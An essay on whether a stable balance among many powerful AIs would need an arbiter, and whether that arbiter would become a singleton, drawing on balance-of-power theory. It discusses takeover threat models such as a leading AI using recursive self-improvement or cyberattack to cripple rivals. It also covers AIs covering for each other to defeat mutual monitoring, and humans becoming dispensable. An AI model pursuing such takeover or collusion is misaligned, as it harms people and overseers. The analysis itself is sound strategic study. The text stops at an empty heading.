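# Does a stable balance among many AIs require an arbiter, and would the arbiter become a singleton?

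## The question, the terms and the argument step by step

A multipolar AI world is one in which several powerful AIs exist side by side and none can overcome the rest. Many people prefer this to a world under a single AI, company or government, because of the old political idea that power does less harm when it has rivals. But it isn't obvious that rivals would stay evenly matched. If they need an arbiter to watch them, settle their disputes and punish rule-breakers, it must be able to punish even the strongest of them. An arbiter that strong starts to look like the single ruler that people hoped the rivalry would prevent.

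The preference seems to be common. In all nine polls that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, ran on Twitter, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let one group monopolise it. Jack Clark, who passes on the results in the newsletter Import AI (2023), calls the polls extremely unscientific but probably high-signal. Buterin also reports the theory behind the preference, which is that if many companies develop many AIs and none grows far stronger than the others, then even with superintelligent machines "we can retain a balance of power". It is much harder to say how that balance would be retained than to imagine power starting out spread among many groups.

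### Who the "many AIs" might be

The phrase "many AIs" can mean AI systems that pursue goals of their own, or companies and states that use AI as an instrument. Segal counts the players in the second way in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Segal sees two dominant states, the United States and China, and a group of middle powers that hope to make the AI world multipolar. But private firms such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold most of the knowledge of how to build the models, and Segal treats them as geopolitical actors too. The number of players therefore depends on whether one counts AI systems, states, firms or some combination of them.

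The answer to the main question can also depend on it. Two AI developers in the same country already live under an arbiter. They share a legislature, courts and a police force, so neither has to deter the other from sending in troops. The open question is whether that arbiter can still control them. Segal's account of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives mixed evidence, because the state could punish the company but also relied on it. The two fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model, Claude, in operations in Iran.

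States have no court or police above them that can compel them. AI systems fall somewhere between having an arbiter and having none. An operator who can switch a system off is a crude arbiter for it. If the operator loses that ability, the system's position is much more like a state's.

Motives may differ too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, since power is useful for most things. The paper grants that the claim has some truth. Absolute power, or something close to it, would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, meaning agents that choose whatever has the best average outcome by their own standards. But in a complicated multipolar world, where even the strongest agents cannot hope for absolute power and trying to get it is risky, the claim predicts rather little about what agents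 will do.

If that is right, a balance among AI systems partly sustains itself by keeping supremacy out of reach, which removes the incentive to upset the balance. But that incentive returns once one system comes close to supremacy, which is when the balance most needs support.

### Anarchy, polarity and balance

Most of the relevant theory comes from the study of international relations, where "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above the actors, not disorder. States under anarchy sign treaties, trade, and keep most of their promises most of the time, but no higher body can make them do so. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who did most to make the idea central to the field, called anarchy a permissive cause of war because nothing above states stops them from fighting. Alexander Wendt replied that anarchy by itself does not force states into rivalry, because what they make of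 it depends on the identities and interests they have formed through dealing with each other. Much the same disagreement applies to AIs. On Waltz's view, the absence of a higher authority would push even unaggressive AIs towards suspicion, while Wendt's view implies that a good deal would depend on their history together.

Polarity is the number of first-rank actors in a system. A system is unipolar with one, bipolar with two and multipolar with more. Polarity alone does not determine whether there is a balance of power, which is a distribution in which no actor can overcome the others because they can combine against it. For example, Segal calls the present AI world bipolar, but puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of the computing power used to train and run AI models) at about 75 per cent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. If computing power were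 the only kind of power, everyone else together could not have matched the United States, and this bipolar world would not have been in balance. Other kinds of power also matter, which is one reason real balances are hard to measure.

A toy case avoids the problem of measuring power. Suppose five AIs hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of all power. When they fight, alone or in alliance, the side with the larger total wins.

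An earlier version of this rule appears in Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose's 1989 book *The Balance of Power*. The book is built around a game whose only explicit rule, stated in the chapter *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, is that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. The game has no judges, binding promises or defender's advantage. The strongest of the five AIs could beat any other single AI, but would face 70 per cent of the total if the other four combined.

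### Three meanings of "stable"

Whether this arrangement is stable depends on what has to stay the same. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) examines how the number of independent actors in a system relates to its stability, and defines stability in two ways. For the whole system, it is the probability that no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not break out. For a single nation, it is the probability of staying independent without having to fight for its survival.

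Their definition combines three conditions, which we can call no supremacy, survival and peace. Survival here has the stricter meaning that every actor survives, and peace means no war at all. One condition can hold while another fails. For example, among the five AIs, those with 30, 25 and 20 per cent of all power could gang up on the one with 10 per cent and split its holdings equally. Nobody would then have much more than a third of all power, so there would still be no supremacy, but the survival condition would fail because one AI would be gone.

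Or the weaker four could attack the strongest to stop it growing, breaking the peace to protect the balance. Some writers have understood the European balance in much this way. George Quester, in a passage that Niou, Ordeshook and Rose quote at the head of their chapter, describes uninvolved powers joining whichever side seems to be losing a war, so that the loser does not disappear into "an emerging colossus". Their joining widens the war in order to prevent any one power from becoming supreme.

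A stable balance can mean that no actor is supreme, that the actors are at peace, or that every actor survives. A single ruler might keep the peace and let every other actor live, but its existence would violate the first condition. The claim that many AIs need an arbiter is therefore three claims, one for each meaning of stability. For example, if rivals reliably cut down anyone who grew too strong but fought constantly to do it, they might need an arbiter to keep the peace but not to prevent supremacy.

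There is also a mathematician's sense of the word, which is easy to confuse with these. Lewis Fry Richardson, who in the 1930s wrote down equations for arms races, meant by stability that a system returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020), in *Stabilność systemu międzynarodowego*, a Polish review of this literature, sets out the model for two hostile states with arms levels x and y:

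dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Each state arms faster the more arms its rival has (k and l) and more slowly as its own arsenal becomes a burden (α and β). Each also has a grievance that does not depend on arms (g and h). With positive constants, the race settles down if αβ is greater than kl, meaning the burdens outweigh the reactions. If both burdens are 2, both reactions are 1 and both grievances are 1, each side settles at an arms level of 1. If the reactions rise to 1.9, the equilibrium is still stable, but each side settles at 10. A race can therefore be stable in Richardson's sense while both rivals are heavily armed, and the equations don't model who would survive if they fought.

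Krzyżanowska-Skowronek finds that theorists studying the same problems of stability have often reached different and even opposite conclusions, and attributes this to their starting assumptions and simplified models. Waltz thought a system with two great powers was the most stable, Deutsch and Singer thought one with more than two was, and William Wohlforth thought one with a single great power was. Because "stability" can mean different things, some of this disagreement is probably only about the word.

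### What an arbiter does

An arbiter is a body that does one or more of three jobs for the others: monitoring, judging and enforcing. Monitoring means finding out what the members are doing, such as whether one is secretly training a much stronger model. Judging means deciding whether what they did breaks a rule. This is separate from monitoring because two members can agree on every fact about a training run and still dispute whether their treaty allowed it. Enforcing means making the rule-breaker stop or penalizing it.

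Inspection, adjudication and enforcement don't have to belong to one institution. An inspectorate can publish its findings and leave the response to the members, and two companies can take a dispute to a private arbitrator who has no police. People tend to picture the three functions together because inside a state the inspectors, the courts and the police answer to the same constitution.

The separation matters because the jobs have different requirements. A monitor needs access, and a judge needs the parties' acceptance. Only enforcement seems to need superior force, and only if the arbiter does the enforcing itself. The worry that an arbiter would be too powerful is therefore mostly about the enforcer. But a monitor that can see inside every powerful AI knows things that nobody else knows, and might use that knowledge to gain another kind of power.

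### What a singleton is

The philosopher Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" to mean a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

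Bostrom uses the term broadly. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It may contain any number of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. This last case is more or less a description of the ideal arbiter, and Bostrom counts it as a singleton.

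A hegemon is easy to mistake for a singleton. It is the strongest member of a system and can lead it and shape its rules, but it cannot rule the other members outright. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoping that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the United States was a hegemon. It led, but other states kept their own governments and armies, some of them with nuclear weapons.

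A monopoly is control of one market. A company that sold all the world's advanced AI would have a monopoly, but as long as a government could break it up, it would lack a singleton's power to prevent threats to its own existence. Bostrom treats world government as only one type of singleton. He describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as attempts at limited forms of world government, but neither qualifies as a singleton because neither could have stopped its strongest members from leaving.

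Bostrom's concept of a singleton, at its broadest, is too wide for the present question because it includes a self-enforcing moral code that has spread everywhere, even without a headquarters or ruler. The code might tell its followers to favour other followers. If enough agents accept it, and monitoring and enforcing compliance is feasible enough, those still outside have a selfish reason to join, and eventually everyone does. Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, and a bare rule against attacking one's neighbours might not meet that condition. But a balance among powerful AIs that was orderly enough to last would need its members to coordinate against cheats, share information and agree on what counts as cheating, which seems sufficient to meet it.

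On this broad reading, nearly any well-ordered balance is already a singleton. It is then trivially true that a lasting balance leads to one, and this is no cause for alarm.

From here on, "singleton" means only an agency that all the others together could not remove. The shared code no longer counts, because there is no agency apart from the members who follow it. The subtle enforcer still counts, however modest its duties, if the others could not remove it. Removal covers any method that would actually work, whether force, a vote or cutting off the electricity. A democratic world republic is a borderline case. The others can remove it if its officials would have to leave office after losing an election, because the army or the machines would obey the result, but not if the officials would leave only by choice.

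A singleton can also come about in more than one way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the route that gets the most attention: one actor develops superintelligence first, gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to defeat all rivals together), forcibly stops every other AI programme and makes its dominance permanent. Bostrom allows for a gentler route, in which support for a singleton grows because people want to solve coordination problems such as dangerous arms races. The worry about arbiters concerns this gentler route, in which members who don't seek supreme power could still create a singleton by setting up an arbiter to stop anyone from gaining such power.

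### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. Many AIs of similar power will not stay in balance by themselves.
2. So a lasting balance needs an arbiter.
3. An arbiter can enforce rules against the strong only if it outmatches any group of them.
4. A body that strong is a singleton.
5. A singleton carries the dangers that plurality was meant to avoid.

If all five hold, either the balance fails, and quite possibly one AI becomes a singleton, or the members preserve the balance by building an arbiter that is itself a singleton.

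The opening claim, that balances do not maintain themselves, has some support. Although Deutsch and Singer thought many powers safer than two, they concluded that even multipolar systems run on balance-of-power rules destroy themselves in the long run. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) offers a similar conjecture about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In it, Δ is what an agent stands to gain from confrontation, compared with going along peacefully. The paper's formal results cover one AGI facing one human. Its conjecture for many agents is that peace requires Δ to be negative for every advanced agent, and that if even one has Δ at zero or above, some conflict is part of the only equilibrium.

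The condition that every agent prefers peace can be hard to meet when there are many agents. If each agent independently had a 95 per cent chance of preferring peace, the probability that all of them did would be 77 per cent for five agents and 8 per cent for fifty. Real AIs would not be independent, since many share training methods and data, so these figures illustrate the pattern but do not estimate the actual probabilities. The conjecture is also about peace, and a world with some conflict might still never produce a supreme power.

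The need for an arbiter does not strictly follow from this. A balance that will not keep itself needs something more, and an arbiter is one candidate. The remedies in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* include international agreements, verification of AI systems and perhaps "jointly monitored off-switches". These are jobs for an arbiter, but "jointly" leaves open whether a separate body does them or the members do them for each other, as the followers of Bostrom's moral code would.

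The claim about strength applies to an arbiter that enforces alone against members who may band together. In the worst case, it must be stronger than all of them combined. An arbiter that could count on some members to help it against others would need less strength, and one that only monitored or judged might need no force at all. If an arbiter can defeat every possible group of members, the narrower definition almost implies that it is a singleton. The one gap is that the others might still be able to remove it if it depended on chips, power or staff that they control.

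The last premise is about values as much as power. Bostrom points out that a singleton that goes bad ruins the whole civilisation, but he also thinks a good one could do things that no collection of rivals can. Someone might accept every earlier step and conclude that people should stop trying to keep power divided and work on building the right singleton instead, which might save the future but would give up the balance.

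## How many AIs could stay in balance with nobody in charge

There is an old and fairly strong argument that, contrary to the first premise, many AIs of similar power would stay in balance by themselves. The argument doesn't require any of them to want a balance, or even to have the idea of one.

### Balancing without a plan

Suppose several AIs share a world and none can be sure what the others intend. Each has most to fear from the rival that could do it the most damage, usually the strongest. If the strongest attacks another AI, the rest can help the attacker or the victim. Helping the attacker may win them a large share of the gains, but it leaves them with a stronger neighbour and one fewer rival to restrain it. Helping the victim keeps the strongest AI about as strong as it was. So an AI that cares only about its own safety should usually join the weaker side. Once the leader backs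 down, the coalition's members have as much to fear from each other as from the leader, and the coalition breaks up until the next threat. A leader that can foresee this won't attack, so the balance may be working even when no coalition forms.

Theorists disagree about how deliberate a balance of power has to be. Quincy Wright, in *A Study of War* (1942), described it as a system designed to convince every state that an aggressor would meet "an invincible combination of the others". Hans Morgenthau thought a balance follows necessarily when several nations strive for power. Waltz compared it to a market, where firms seeking only profit produce a price that none of them chose. Only the undesigned kind threatens the first premise, since a balance that needs a designer may well need a manager too.

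Suppose the strongest of the five AIs, which hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of all power, attacks the second strongest. It would win if no other AI joined the fight. The AI with 20 per cent can prevent this by joining the victim, which makes the fight 45 against 30. Or it can join the attacker. If those two win and divide the victim's power in proportion to their own, they end up with 45 and 30 per cent, while the small AIs still have 15 and 10. The helper is now 1.5 times as strong as before, but it is much less safe, because the leader needs only a little more than 5 extra percentage points to outweigh everyone else combined and could get them by absorbing either of the small AIs.

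Whether it would turn the offer down depends on how far ahead it looks. An AI that cared mainly about the near future might take the 10 points, but one that looked two moves ahead probably wouldn't, and a powerful AI should easily be able to look that far. States have a mixed record at this kind of foresight, but they have had slower communications and worse information than AIs are likely to have.

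### Two powers or many

Deutsch and Singer thought balancing would work better with more actors, partly because the number of relationships grows faster than the number of actors. Among n actors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two actors, 10 for five and 45 for ten. Each pair can trade and cooperate as well as quarrel, and two actors that oppose each other on one matter may need each other on another. In a summary of the debate over the number of powers, Haas (1970) calls this the "interaction opportunity" hypothesis. Haas identifies its central claim as the idea that crosscutting alliances stabilize a system and are most likely when there are many powers. With only two powers, such alliances can't form because every dispute is with the same opponent.

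Deutsch and Singer's other argument is that more actors should mean fewer wars because each actor has less attention to give each rival. If an actor in a system of n divides its attention equally among the n − 1 others, each of them gets all of it when n is two, a quarter when n is five and a ninth when n is ten. The argument assumes that an actor has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two can drift into armed conflict. If that minimum is 20 per cent, actors in a system of five can still fight each other, but those in a system of seven are too distracted.

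This second argument applies poorly to AIs. A foreign ministry has a limited number of senior people, whereas an AI can run another copy of itself for each rival, as long as it has the computing power. The equal division is also doubtful. Balancing works only if everyone watches the strongest member, so if ten AIs all do this, which rivals they ignore is not random. The crosscutting argument applies better, provided the AIs specialise enough to have things to trade.

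Waltz drew the opposite conclusion, in a 1964 article and then in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). With two great powers, each knows who the danger is. Each relies on its own efforts, so an ally that defects or starts a reckless war can't ruin it. With five, a government has to guess who will join whom, and it can guess wrong. It can also leave resisting an aggressor to another government, which may be hoping to do the same. Waltz could point to the relative peace since 1945, but both superpowers also had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much having only two great powers contributed.

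Deutsch and Singer agreed with Waltz that two rivals watch each other constantly, but they thought this much attention leads to fights, while Waltz thought it prevents mistakes. Which view is right for AIs probably depends on whether wars between them would come from hostility that builds up over time or from misjudging what the other side will do.

A further difficulty with two AIs is that the weaker one has nobody to join. If the larger total always wins, a pair at 51 and 49 per cent is therefore not in balance. Two can be stable only if something else makes victory too difficult or damaging to pursue, such as strong defences or a threat to sabotage the other side's AI projects. Waltz's superpowers had this kind of protection, but two AIs might not.

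Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled the problem as a game without binding agreements and found that any number of actors from two to five can be stable, even when one actor's gain is always another's loss. In one well-defined sense, three is the most stable number. Wagner also found that conflict of interest promotes stability, and the three-actor case shows roughly why. If A and B destroy C, whichever of them took the larger share can then destroy the other. Each therefore has a reason to stop short of destroying C, and that reason is stronger the more their interests conflict and weaker if they trust each other.

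Wagner also found that every type of system has at least one distribution of power that brings peace as well as stability. So, in theory, a balance can satisfy all three meanings of stability with nobody in charge. But this holds for particular distributions, and the result doesn't imply that a real group of AIs would start in one.

### Which members the balance protects

The number of actors is a poor guide to stability because the distribution of power among them matters so much. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, who developed the fullest theory of this, distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is "system stable" when no state risks losing its sovereignty, and "resource stable" when shares of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a later test of the theory using simulations over the internet, explains that resource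 stability guarantees system stability, because if nobody's share can change, nobody's share can fall to zero. But system stability does not require resource stability, since members can keep gaining and losing power indefinitely without any of them disappearing.

System stability is the survival condition described earlier. It rules out supremacy, because an actor that could overcome all the others would put them all at risk, but it implies little about whether the actors will be at peace.

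Whether a member survives depends on whether it is "essential", meaning that at least one losing coalition would win if it joined. In the group with power levels of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, a coalition needs more than 50 to win. The weakest AI is essential because it can join the AIs with 30 and 15 and raise their total from 45 to 55. The other four are essential by the same test. The strongest AI can turn 9 losing coalitions into winning ones, and the others can do so for 7, 5, 3 and 3, so the two weakest are tied even though one has 50% more power than the other.

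Being essential protects a member because it always has something to offer. Suppose the three largest AIs plan to divide up the smallest. The smallest can propose to the AIs with 30 and 15 points that the three of them attack the other two instead. That would give the attackers 45 points to divide instead of 10, so the strongest AI has a reason to abandon the original plan. The two AIs under threat can then make offers of their own. In the theory, all the essential members survive because a better offer can always break up a plan to attack them.

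The balance does not protect a member without that kind of leverage. Suppose five AIs have shares of 34, 33, 31, 1 and 1. Any two of the three large AIs can beat the third, with or without the small ones, and no large AI can beat the other two, even with both small ones helping. The small AIs therefore never affect the outcome. If the large three absorb them and end up at, say, 34, 33 and 33, the balance among the three is as good as before, so anyone who cares only about the balance has no reason to object.

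An AI's share of power doesn't by itself determine whether it is essential. If four AIs hold 27, 27, 26 and 20 per cent, any two of the first three have a majority, and the fourth is dispensable because adding it never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If three AIs hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent, the smallest decides every contest between the other two.

Even that AI may have to give up resources to stay safe, because the two giants could agree to split its 2 points and finish at 50 each. In the theory, a threatened member can escape by giving some of its resources to a stronger one until the stronger one has exactly half. Here the small AI would hand over 1 point, making the shares 50, 49 and 1. The giant with 49 would then refuse any division that gave the leader more than half, and the leader would gain nothing from any other division. Nobody can gain by fighting, so the shares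 stay where they are.

This answers the first premise by showing that selfish actors can preserve one another without a judge or a police force. Uncomfortably, though, the shares are most secure when one actor holds exactly half of all power, and a little extra growth would make that actor supreme. The rest of the theory complicates this simple result by allowing for growth, geography, preventive war and the costs of war. The proof also assumes that everyone can measure power accurately and calculate everyone else's best offer. AIs might come closer to that than governments have, but they would also have good reasons to hide how strong they were.

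### Poland and the place of humans

Poland is the standard example of a balance that protected the great powers at the expense of a smaller one. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria together took about 30 per cent of its territory. Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted the deal partly to keep Austria and Russia from going to war over Russia's gains against the Ottoman Empire. If all three grew together, none had to fear the others' growth. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three powers divided what was left. There was no Polish state again until 1918.

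The partitions were a success for relations among the three. None of them became supreme, and they avoided the war Frederick was worried about. But the system failed completely by the stricter standard that every actor survives.

Poland was among the largest countries in Europe in 1772, but any single member of its parliament could block legislation, its army was small, and Russia had long interfered in its politics. It could therefore contribute little to a coalition despite its size.

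Humans could end up in a similar position. They now have a great deal of leverage because they own the computers and power stations that AIs run on. But suppose that one day AIs hold nearly all the power and humans keep 2 per cent. If three AIs hold 34, 33 and 31 per cent, humans are dispensable, and a balance among the AIs doesn't protect them. If two AIs hold 49 per cent each, humans decide which one prevails. A reader's reply to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that makes the Foresight Institute's case for a world of many AIs, raises the possibility that humans could be unable to control or defeat a superintelligence, yet still swing a conflict between two of them by taking sides.

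Relying on this leverage would be unwise, because it lasts only while the two AIs are almost exactly level and disappears if they make a deal with each other. Large and slow-moving resources may also matter less than they seem to, as Poland found. Humans would be safer if some of the AIs valued human survival for its own sake, because those AIs would defend people who were useless as allies. But then the AIs' values would protect humans, and the balance would help only by keeping those AIs from being overrun.

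Defenders of a plural AI world therefore have to show both that the AIs would balance each other and that the balance would be good for people. Most of their arguments focus on one or the other.

### Coalitions against a leading AI

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has applied the coalition argument to AI most directly, in a January 2026 essay that Millidge labels highly speculative. The essay uses "AI monotheism" for a future in which one AI controls everything, and "AI polytheism" for a future in which many AIs of roughly equal power persist for a long time. Millidge takes the position of an AI that wants to become a singleton and works out what would help or hinder it.

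Whether one AI can overpower the rest depends largely on how far ahead it is and how fast it can improve itself. Many singleton scenarios rest on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. Millidge argues that a small lead becomes overwhelming only if capability doubles in much less time than the leader's head start. Suppose every AI's power doubles at the same rate and the leader is three months ahead. If doubling takes six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as strong as each follower, and any two followers can beat it. If doubling takes two weeks, the leader is about 90 times as strong, and a coalition of four followers has no chance.

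In general, four equal followers can hold a leader in check if its head start is less than two doubling times, and sixteen can if it is less than four. Adding followers helps, but slowly, because their number has to double to offset each further doubling of the leader's power.

Millidge leans weakly towards the slower case. Training a successor model seemed to take three to six months, which leaves time for few cycles in a close race. Returns also seem to diminish, since each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the training resources used for the last. Chips and power stations take months or years to build, however intelligent the builder is. But an AI might learn new skills without a full retraining, or improve the ordinary software around it, and either could happen much faster.

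Even without a runaway, a small advantage might compound, because larger powers have more resources to invest and so grow more. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player competing against the computer reaches a point where nobody can stop them. In games between several humans, the players usually see this coming and combine against whoever is ahead. After many rounds of diplomacy they tend to settle into two "supercoalitions", occasionally three, which are almost perfectly matched and stay at war with each other for the rest of the game.

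Millidge considers this a reasonable model of what AIs would do if none won early, and concludes that a singleton would then be very unlikely over the medium term. This is only partly reassuring, because no AI becomes supreme but there is no peace either. Splitting into two permanent blocs also removes the crosscutting ties that Deutsch and Singer relied on. Ten AIs form 45 pairs, but once they are in two blocs, the only conflict that matters is the one between the blocs. If the blocs are nearly equal, one defection could decide the contest.

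Millidge points out limits to the comparison with games. Coalitions form more easily in a game than they did in history, because players can talk instantly and most of them play to win, while empires wanted things besides relative power. AIs could also talk instantly, but whether they would play to win depends on their goals. The real world also offers more than a fixed prize, and Millidge suggests that the AIs might escape the stalemate by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to their power. That would be better than endless war for those with power to bargain with. A human population with 2 per cent of the power would get 2 per cent of the universe, provided the others counted it as a party to the deal.

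Millidge notes that many safety measures that stop a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) from taking over would also stop an aligned AI from removing its misaligned rivals. Effective measures therefore make it more likely that many AIs will coexist, whether or not that is safer.

### What stronger defences would change

The argument so far assumes that the larger side always wins. If an attacker instead needs more than twice the defender's strength, a leader must hold over two-thirds of all power, rather than just over half, to defeat everyone else together. This helps the balance, but it also means the others can cut the leader down only while it holds less than a third. Between one-third and two-thirds, the leader can neither defeat the others nor be cut down by them, because strong defences also protect an AI that has already grown too large.

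An advantage for attackers is more dangerous. If an attacker needs only half the defender's strength to win, an AI with 34 per cent of all power can defeat the others, which together hold 66 per cent, by attacking first. The others can defeat it the same way, so both sides have a reason to strike first.

Millidge thinks cyberattack would be the fastest way for a leading AI to cripple its competitors. In Millidge's view, defence generally seems to have the advantage in cyber conflict, especially with AI helping the defenders, but a superintelligence that had fully improved itself might well be a formidable attacker. Millidge also expects AI to spread through the economy early, leaving fewer easy advantages for a newcomer to seize. As long as attack is no easier than defence and most AIs are aligned, the others could contain a single rogue AI and eventually shut it down. Shutting it down would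 require attacking it, however, which is easy if the rogue has 2 per cent of all power but may be impossible if it has 40 per cent.

A moderate advantage of defence over attack does little to protect very small members. An AI or a human population with 10 per cent of all power could hold out against the other 90 per cent only if defence were at least nine times as effective as attack.

### Spreading the technology

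In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam (2026), a computer scientist and science fiction writer, relies less on coalitions than on widespread access to AI. Naam contrasts a Singleton world, whose safety depends on one AI being designed perfectly, with a Plural world, whose safety comes from billions of people having powerful AI, from decentralised systems that can absorb damage, and from "the checks and balances of distributed capabilities". Naam accepts that the Plural world would have accidents and malicious users, but replies that earlier technologies did too and that most of them improved life overall. Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want tight control, because the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

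Assigning the burden of proof does little to settle the question. History offers plenty of evidence about concentrated human power but hardly any about many superintelligent AIs, and that lack of evidence is as much a problem for the Plural world as for the Singleton one. A reader of Naam's article objected that diversity is not good in itself, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

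In a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam says more about how the balance would work. He argues that wide access helps defenders secure their own systems. Competition between several companies that keep their models private reduces the danger of monopoly, and models that anyone can download reduce it further. Naam would also like the AI community "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Members would then monitor one another, and no separate body would need special access. This works as long as the AIs don't cover for each other.

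Naam assumes that giving everybody the same tools helps defenders at least as much as attackers. This is plausible for software, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it before an attacker uses it. It is less obvious for biology, where designing a pathogen might take far less time than vaccinating a population. Naam also assumes that AI will keep spreading if companies compete, and that no company will be able to get far ahead of the others.

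Buterin is less willing to count on that. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, he argued for spreading technology deliberately, and since 2023 he has urged developers to put defensive technologies first. On this view, people have to bring about both diffusion and an advantage for defence, so the balance depends partly on policy.

The disagreement with some AI safety thinkers is sharpest in Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Buterin objects to what Alexander calls "plan C". Under this plan, safety-minded companies would race to widen their lead over the rest, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, work on making one AI safe, and release it just before their less careful competitors catch up. Buterin considers this "small-coalition" thinking, in which a few people who are sure of their own good intentions prepare to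 decide for everyone. He prefers a "large-coalition" approach and sympathizes with the laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that publish their models' weights, the numbers others need to run them.

By Millidge's reasoning, plan C also weakens the balance where it is most sensitive, because a longer lead makes a coalition of followers too weak to counter the leader. Millidge remarks that if a singleton would be bad, a company that can't win the race may still do good by staying close behind the winner. Someone who thinks the alternative to plan C is a reckless singleton would object that the race is already winner-take-all and that it matters who wins.

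*Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges the risks of a plural world more openly than the other arguments here. It lists "inherent instability" among them, because some AI may always be attempting a takeover. But it argues that pursuing sole control is also destabilising. Many rivals already hold weapons that could destroy civilisation, and they might attack a project that seemed likely to achieve sole control before it succeeded, so the attempt to create a singleton could start the war that a singleton was supposed to prevent.

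According to the post, engineers can build an advantage for defence. One example is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs. Mathematicians can prove that the components stay isolated, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically gain control of the others. Autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood attack in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military research agency. A world of AIs running on such systems would be harder to seize all at once, although a proof about software doesn't protect the people who run it or the power supply.

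The post's account of cooperation draws on work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. Two rivals who would both prefer peace may still fight because neither can trust the other's promise. If each could verify that the other would cooperate with a cooperator, they could make a credible agreement without a central broker. Present AIs are neural networks, and it is much harder to predict their behaviour by inspecting them than it is with an ordinary program, so this is more a research programme than a safeguard.

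All of these proposals become much weaker if small actors can do unlimited damage. The Foresight post calls this the "small-kills-all" risk, and Naam says he would change his mind if "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". The arithmetic of coalitions assumes that an AI with 1 per cent of all power can do about 1 per cent of the harm. If that AI could release a pandemic, the others could still defeat it, but the pandemic would already have started.

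## Why balances of power fail, and whether AIs would make failure faster

If selfish states preserve one another, history should contain few cases of one state conquering the rest. Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But most of the evidence for this theory came from modern Europe, where it was also developed, so it had never had much of a test.

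### How often balances have held

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tested balance-of-power theory on other places and periods. Its eight case studies run from Assyria in 900 BCE to East Asia in 1900 CE and include Greece, Rome, India, China and the Americas. The contributors also wrote a joint paper on the project, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

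They counted an action as balancing only if its purpose was to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. A state that sided with the strongest power against a hated neighbour was therefore not balancing, even if its reasons were defensive. But if states combined against a rising power and lost, that still supported the idea that threats provoke balancing. Without this allowance the theory would have failed at once, because in the cases they studied "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

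Kaufman and colleagues use "hegemony" to mean one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. They allow for many degrees of it, the most extreme being a single empire, so the term covers both Ming China's authority over Korea and Vietnam and the Roman Empire. Some of the failures in the book therefore left the weaker states in existence and fell far short of producing a singleton.

A reader's blog summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), says the book's overall finding is that balancing has played a role about half of the time. If that is right, the first premise is too strong as a law, since plenty of balances did maintain themselves. It is still reasonable as a warning, because few people would want to rely on a mechanism with that record when one failure might be permanent.

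Nexon (2009) also found strong evidence against the view that balance is the "normal condition" of international politics in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Nexon leaves room for a weaker theory, in which anarchy pushes states to worry about each other's power but need not produce a balance.

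Europe looks different, at least on land. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined coalitions over the last five centuries. They found that European states often combined against a power that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became rarer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this happened because sea powers cared more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory.

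A leading AI company is in some ways more like a sea power than a land power. It makes money by selling access, and its customers gain from its growth, so hardly anybody has a reason to unite against it. This is fine as long as the leader still wants customers. But an AI that had been working as a programmer might be able to turn to conquest rather quickly, whereas Britain could not have turned its navy, in a few months, into an army able to occupy Europe.

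### How Qin beat six rivals

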